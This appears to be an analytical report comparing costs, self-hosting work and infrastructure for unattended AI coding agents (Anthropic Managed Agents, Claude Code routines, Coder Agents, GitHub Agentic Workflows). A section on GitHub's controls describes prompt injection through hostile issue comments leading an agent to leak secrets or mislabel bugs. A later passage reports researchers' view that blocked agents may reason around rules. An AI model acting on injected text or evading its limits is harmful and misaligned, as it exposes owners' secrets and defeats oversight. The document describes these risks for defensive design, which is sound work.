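| Monthly cost | Managed Agents | Coder Agents |
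|---|---|---|
| Storing new text in the cache | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Rereading text from the cache | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Claude's output | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Running time, 1,000 hours | $80 | None |
| Workspaces, 3,000 hours | Included | $150 |
| Control plane and database | Included | Unknown, depends on the customer's set-up |
| Licence | None | Unknown for Premium and AI Premium, free for Community |
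| **Known total** | **$3,980** | **$4,050** |

Each run costs $1.30 in tokens and less than three cents in running time. Claude Code costs an average of $13 per developer for each day of use, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by the software vendor Morph, or about as much as ten of these runs.

The $70 difference between the totals is too small to matter, since Coder's loop would add $390 if it used 10% more tokens than Anthropic's. Without caching, the tokens would cost $26,400 instead of $3,900. Sonnet 5.5 would halve the $3,900 bill, while Fable 5.2 would raise it to $6,600.

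The Premium licence could matter far more. At the AWS Marketplace price, it would cost about $4,170 a month before any consumption costs, which is more than the model would cost. A company that already pays for Premium for its developers' workspaces would pay nothing extra for up to five agents.

Five agents are enough for this workload if the bugs aren't urgent. Starting at midnight, they would finish all 100 runs at 6:40 a.m. A company that wanted all the runs done by 1 a.m. would need AI Premium and about 600 hours of Agent Time a month.

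If the same runs were set up as routines, they would use up the subscription allowance first and then cost up to $3,900 a month in usage credits. The loop described earlier, in which a routine's failed repair starts the routine again, would cost $39 an hour at 30 runs an hour once the allowance was gone.

The estimate leaves out staff time. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one hour of maintenance a week adds more than $400 a month, over five times Anthropic's fee for running time. Managed Agents customers also have some of this cost, because they must maintain the application that sends the agent work.

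### The work of self-hosting

A self-hosting customer does these jobs itself:

| Job | Claude Code in a self-hosted environment | Coder Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Build a runner image with the compilers and tools that sessions need | Maintain a template and image for each kind of project |
| Upgrades | Update the runners and test each new image | Upgrade the control plane and read the release notes first |
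| Capacity | Keep enough runners for everyone who is active | Provide enough workspaces and stay within the licence |
| Network rules | Open the few addresses that sessions need and block the rest | Restrict each template and connect the control plane to the model provider |
| Incidents | Find out why a runner disappeared or a session is stuck | Repair the control plane, its database and failed workspaces |

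The fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents needs much the same work as Coder Agents.

The number of runners a company needs for Claude Code depends on how many people own the tasks as well as on the tasks themselves, because a runner serves one owner at a time. A single runner, if large enough, can handle ten routines owned by one engineer, but ten engineers with one routine each need ten runners if the routines start together. Anthropic supplies an orchestrator that starts runners when sessions arrive, which the customer also has to operate.

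Using discounted spare cloud capacity can add work for the operator, because the cloud company can take the machine back at short notice. If a machine disappears without warning during a run, Claude's unfinished turn is lost, and Anthropic's servers can take several minutes, sometimes longer, to give the session to another runner. An operator who knows when the machine will stop can set the runner to finish before then.

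Network faults can be hard to recognise. Claude Code receives its responses as a continuous stream, but some corporate proxies hold a response back until it is complete. The developer then sees the session start but receives no response. Anthropic provides an automated test that the customer can run on a new image to catch problems before developers encounter them.

Somebody has to make sure that unused Coder workspaces stop. Users of the Community edition can schedule shutdowns, but only the paid plans let administrators enforce schedules, set quotas or clean up abandoned workspaces. Premium customers can call Coder's support at any hour for help with configuration and upgrades, but they still have to make any repairs themselves. They also have to show auditors that their installation is secure, because Coder's yearly security audit covers only the company and how it develops software.

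### Anthropic's advice

Anthropic's self-hosted environments let companies run Claude Code sessions on their own machines. When it released them, Anthropic strongly recommended its hosted offering for most enterprises instead, because they would have no infrastructure to maintain. It told companies that self-host to assign a platform team to set up and maintain the environments.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, though probably not mainly because of extra fees. Sessions in a self-hosted environment use the same allowance as hosted ones, so Anthropic earns as much from them while the customer supplies the machines. But customers who stay on Anthropic's servers depend on it more, and it has fewer unfamiliar networks to support.

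On cost, Anthropic's advice seems right for a company starting from nothing. In the estimate, 1,000 hours of hosting cost $80, and no engineer could maintain a group of runners for that. The advice is less convincing for a company that already has a platform team and working Coder templates, because much of the work is already done. Anthropic was also comparing two versions of its own product, so its advice is of little help in deciding whether to choose Coder.

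### What customers report

Sentry says it built its first integration with Managed Agents in weeks instead of months and no longer has to maintain its own agent infrastructure. Rakuten says it deployed each of its specialist agents within a week. Anthropic selected these accounts for its launch announcement, and the savings they describe are relative to building an agent platform from scratch. Coder customers don't have to write an agent loop either, so the accounts don't show that Managed Agents takes less work than Coder Agents.

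Coder's best example is Dropbox, where a team of two moved 1,000 developers to Coder in four months and cut cloud costs by 30%, according to the AWS Marketplace listing. If both worked on it full time, the move took about eight person-months. The listing's figures come from Coder and cover moving human developers' workspaces, not running agents.

User reviews are mixed on how much work Coder takes. In April 2026, a reviewer on AWS Marketplace called it easy to deploy because it uses Terraform, which his company already used for its other infrastructure, but he thought it could offer managed options. Another reviewer complained in November that a slow workspace or a server fault can stop developers from working even when nothing is wrong with their code.

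None of these customers reports how many hours a month its engineers spend maintaining the system. A company could measure this in a trial by having its own engineers record the time they spend on images, upgrades and failures. Coder offers a free 30-day trial, which is long enough for some routine maintenance but may not include a serious failure.

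## Do unattended agents need new layers of infrastructure?

Unattended agents need some new controls, but most of the infrastructure they run on predates them. Build systems could already start a job on a schedule, run it on a separate machine and keep a log. Their designers did not plan for a job that decides what to do after reading text from strangers, and most of the new work addresses that problem.

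### The two-layer argument

AI Central's *Building Around the Builders*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, argues that companies need one layer of infrastructure to automate unattended runs and another to govern them, and that neither existed a year earlier. A developer who uses a coding agent at a keyboard starts the work and keeps the machine running, and also notices when the agent opens the wrong file or writes something foolish. When the agent runs overnight, nobody does either job. The essay uses Claude Code routines as its example of the automation layer and Coder Agents as its example of the governance layer.

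The essay says twice that the two products launched on the same day, but Anthropic released routines on 14 April and Coder released its beta 22 days later, on 6 May. The mistake probably comes from a conference that Anthropic held in San Francisco on 6 May, which InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) covered. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) announces higher usage limits and four additions to Managed Agents, but not routines. The essay's author may have seen routines presented at the conference and thought they were new.

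Correcting the error removes a striking coincidence from the essay but doesn't weaken its argument, since two companies can respond to the same demand three weeks apart. Some of its other evidence is weaker. AI Central reads the daily caps on routines as a sign that Anthropic treats unattended work as a primary way of using Claude, but a cap of five runs a day could equally be a sign of caution. It also cites a 17-fold increase in the use of Anthropic's API over a year, but that figure includes work that people were watching.

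### Other lists of what agents need

Coder calls the missing piece the "AI Operating Layer". It describes this layer as shared infrastructure beneath all of a company's agents, which lets the company control where they run, what they can access and which models they use, and set rules for their use. The headings of Coder's *An Operating Model For The AI Operating Layer* add auditing and spending controls. Nearly all of this belongs to the essay's second layer.

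Anthropic lists six problems teams face when they put an agent into production: hosting, session management, files, isolation, credentials and observability (being able to reconstruct what the agent did). Its engineers separate the parts of an agent that change often, such as the loop, from interfaces they hope will last, rather than dividing the problems into automation and governance.

The financial technology companies Stripe and Ramp built agents for their own engineers. Stripe's *Minions* describes unattended agents that write more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, and people review all of them. Ramp's agent, Inspect, accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the main repositories, according to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026). Inspect runs in sandboxed virtual machines and has the same access to the development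 environment as Ramp's engineers.

Ona's *What we learned at the Background Agents summit* reports on an online event in May with speakers from Stripe, Uber, the British bank Monzo and others. Ona concluded that the teams had independently arrived at the same five components: sandboxes, connections to internal context, triggers, coordination of many agents, and governance. But not all the teams were independent, since one of the systems, Open Inspect, follows the design of Ramp's Inspect, for which Ramp had published a detailed specification in January. Ona organised the event and sells a platform with these five components.

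| Function | Accounts that include it |
|---|---|
| An isolated machine for the agent's code | Coder, Anthropic, Stripe, Ramp, Ona |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | AI Central, Coder, Anthropic, Stripe, Ona |
| Connections to internal tools and documents | Stripe, Ramp, Ona |
| Triggers | AI Central, Ona |
| A record of what the agent did | Vendors: Coder, Anthropic, Ona |
| Progress that survives an interruption | One vendor: Anthropic |
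| Control over models and spending | One vendor: Coder |
| Coordination of agents across many repositories | One vendor: Ona |
| Fixed steps around the agent's work | Stripe |

When only one vendor lists a function, that vendor sells it, though the function can still be useful. Triggers are the core of the essay's automation layer, but Coder and Anthropic give them little attention in these lists, probably because companies already have several ways to start a job.

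Stripe's fixed steps are ordinary code that runs between the agent's turns. The agent decides how to implement a change, but a program always checks the code's style and pushes the branch. If tests fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more attempt. After the second round of tests, the branch goes to a person, so a bad repair cannot lead to endless further repairs.

### What companies already had

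GitHub is a good test of the claim because it already had a CI system, GitHub Actions, when it built Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub, each agent run is an ordinary Actions run, with the usual triggers, machines, job logs and spending limits. A developer can have Claude Code run there every night, or let an issue tracker start it with a web request. Actions can also hold an agent's changes until a reviewer approves them, using its deployment protection feature.

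The function of the essay's first layer therefore existed before routines. In its launch post, Anthropic says developers were already automating work with Claude Code but had to manage the scheduled jobs and infrastructure themselves. Routines save them that work, which is a good reason to buy the product.

Some companies also had much of the second layer. Stripe's agents run on "devboxes", cloud machines that Stripe built for its engineers "long before LLM coding agents existed". A new devbox is ready within ten seconds. It has no access to real user data or production services, and it can't contact arbitrary addresses on the internet. A mistake should therefore affect only one replaceable machine, so Stripe can let an agent run commands without asking anyone for permission.

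Uber and Monzo had similar advantages, according to Ona. Monzo keeps more than 3,000 small services in one repository, with automatic code analysis and controls on where data can flow, and these applied to its agents too. But these companies had invested heavily in their engineering platforms. A company whose developers work on laptops with different tools and broad credentials has much less to reuse. It may well need to buy something like Coder's workspaces, though they would have been useful before it had any agents.

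### What changes when a program chooses its own actions

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain by default, so an agent there could read login secrets and contact any server. This access is convenient in a normal CI job, which follows steps somebody wrote in advance, but an agent that reads a hostile comment might use it to find a key and publish it.

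CI systems already had a version of this problem, because testing an outsider's pull request means running the outsider's code. GitHub normally withholds secrets from such tests. An agent, however, can do harm because of something it reads, even in a workflow written entirely by trusted colleagues.

Suppose an agent sorts new issues in a public repository every night. With GitHub's recommended settings, a run works roughly like this:

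1. A gateway filters what the agent can read. In public repositories it normally hides text from people outside the project, but this agent has to read strangers' issues, so its owner turns the filter off.
2. The agent works in a container without the model key. A proxy outside the container adds the key to each request, and a firewall blocks addresses that are not on a list.
3. The agent can read the repository but cannot change it. It saves its proposed labels and comments in a buffer.
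4. When the agent finishes, a second AI check can look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code.
5. Ordinary code rejects any kind of change that the owner has not allowed, enforces a maximum number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links.
6. A separate job, with permission to write, applies whatever remains.

Turning off the filter in the first step exposes the agent to prompt injection, so the later steps have to limit the damage. They can stop a hijacked agent from posting a thousand comments, but may not detect that it has labelled a serious security bug unimportant.

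| Function | What companies already had | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Job schedulers and CI triggers | Very little |
| Doing the work | CI machines and development environments | An agent loop and a stored conversation |
| Protecting secrets | Secret stores, which often give the key to the job | A proxy that uses the key without showing it to the agent |
| Limiting access | User accounts, token permissions and firewalls | Rules about what the agent may read, and checks on each change it proposes |
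| Keeping records | Job logs | Prompts, model replies and tool calls |
| Getting approval | Code review and deployment approvals | A way to request more access when nobody is present |

GitHub assembled most of its new controls from familiar parts, such as containers, proxies and separate jobs. It treats agents as an extension of CI rather than a separate system, although it also says they need "novel guardrails". The least familiar controls are those that judge content, because a conventional access rule can determine whether an account may open a pull request but not whether the pull request is a good idea, which still requires human review.

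Ona's *The Self-Driving Codebase* draws a sharper distinction between CI pipelines, which carry out predefined steps, and background agents, which reason about a problem. The distinction is fair and explains why agents need tighter limits, but it doesn't show that they need a separate platform, since GitHub runs agents inside its CI system.

Two security researchers at Ona's summit, Leo Di Donato and Lorenzo Fontana, argued that agents can reason their way around rules written at their own level, such as an editable list of forbidden commands. They recommended enforcing limits in the infrastructure below the agent. Another speaker, Stephen Parkinson, proposed enforcing them in the operating system's kernel, which controls access to files and the network. Confining programs this way is an old idea, but it matters more for agents because a blocked agent may look for another way to finish its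 task.

### One product can do both jobs

The essay's division between automation and governance describes two jobs better than it describes two products. Anthropic, its example of automation, also limits its agents' network access and protects their credentials. The essay uses Coder as its example of governance, but Coder also promotes its agent for automated work started through the API.

GitHub also combines the jobs. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced saved prompts that GitHub's coding agent can run on a schedule, such as hourly or daily. Each automation works in a single repository, and on the Business and Enterprise plans an administrator must enable the agent first. A company that already pays for one of those plans can get basic automation and some governance without adding another vendor.

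Routines and Coder Agents each include their own agent loop, so they do not fit together as the complementary layers AI Central describes. A company that buys both has two agents, and Coder's rules for its agent do not apply to the routines. Coder later came closer to the essay's description when it began to support Anthropic's self-hosted environments. A routine can then start the work while a Coder workspace limits what the routine's commands can reach. That arrangement uses Coder's workspaces but not Coder Agents, the essay's example.

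A company can use the essay's distinction to look for what it lacks. Another scheduler won't help if the company can already start agents at night but cannot restrict their network access. If its workspaces are well restricted but developers still start every task by hand, it may need only a few lines in its CI system.

### Coder's 70% figure

AI Central says companies lack the second layer and cites Coder's finding that 70% of companies run coding agents on infrastructure never designed for them, but the underlying survey does not support that figure.

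The figure comes from a free online questionnaire for engineering leaders and platform teams. *Coder Launches AI Maturity Self-Assessment* (Stephens, 2026) announced the questionnaire in January, and Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026) gives the results from the first 100 organisations to complete it. These organisations chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of companies. People worried about their infrastructure may have been more likely to respond.

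Coder wrote that 70% of respondents were running agents on unsuitable infrastructure, but the question behind that figure was about how standardised the organisations' development environments were. In the same survey, only 61% of respondents were running agents at all. If 70 of the 100 organisations lacked standard environments and 61 used agents, then between 31 and 61 were in both groups. The published results do not narrow that range.

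The claim became stronger as others repeated it. In its May press release, Coder changed "respondents" to "companies" and wrote that "many" teams relied on tools with cloud-hosted orchestration. In AI Central's essay, "many" became "most". The survey results contain no figure for cloud-hosted orchestration. Nearly 80% of respondents were still using code completion or agents that a person directs on a local machine, so most answers came from organisations that had hardly begun to use unattended agents.

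Two members of Coder's marketing staff wrote up the results. Their recommendations include standard environments, central logging and a gateway for model requests, all of which Coder sells, though the advice may still be good. A more useful result for the essay's argument is that only 31% of respondents had organisation-wide AI governance, although this too comes from Coder's self-selected group.

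Even if the figure were correct, it would not show that 70% of companies had a problem. Stripe also runs its agents on machines it did not design for them, and those machines suit the agents well because Stripe had already made them standard, isolated and easy to replace.
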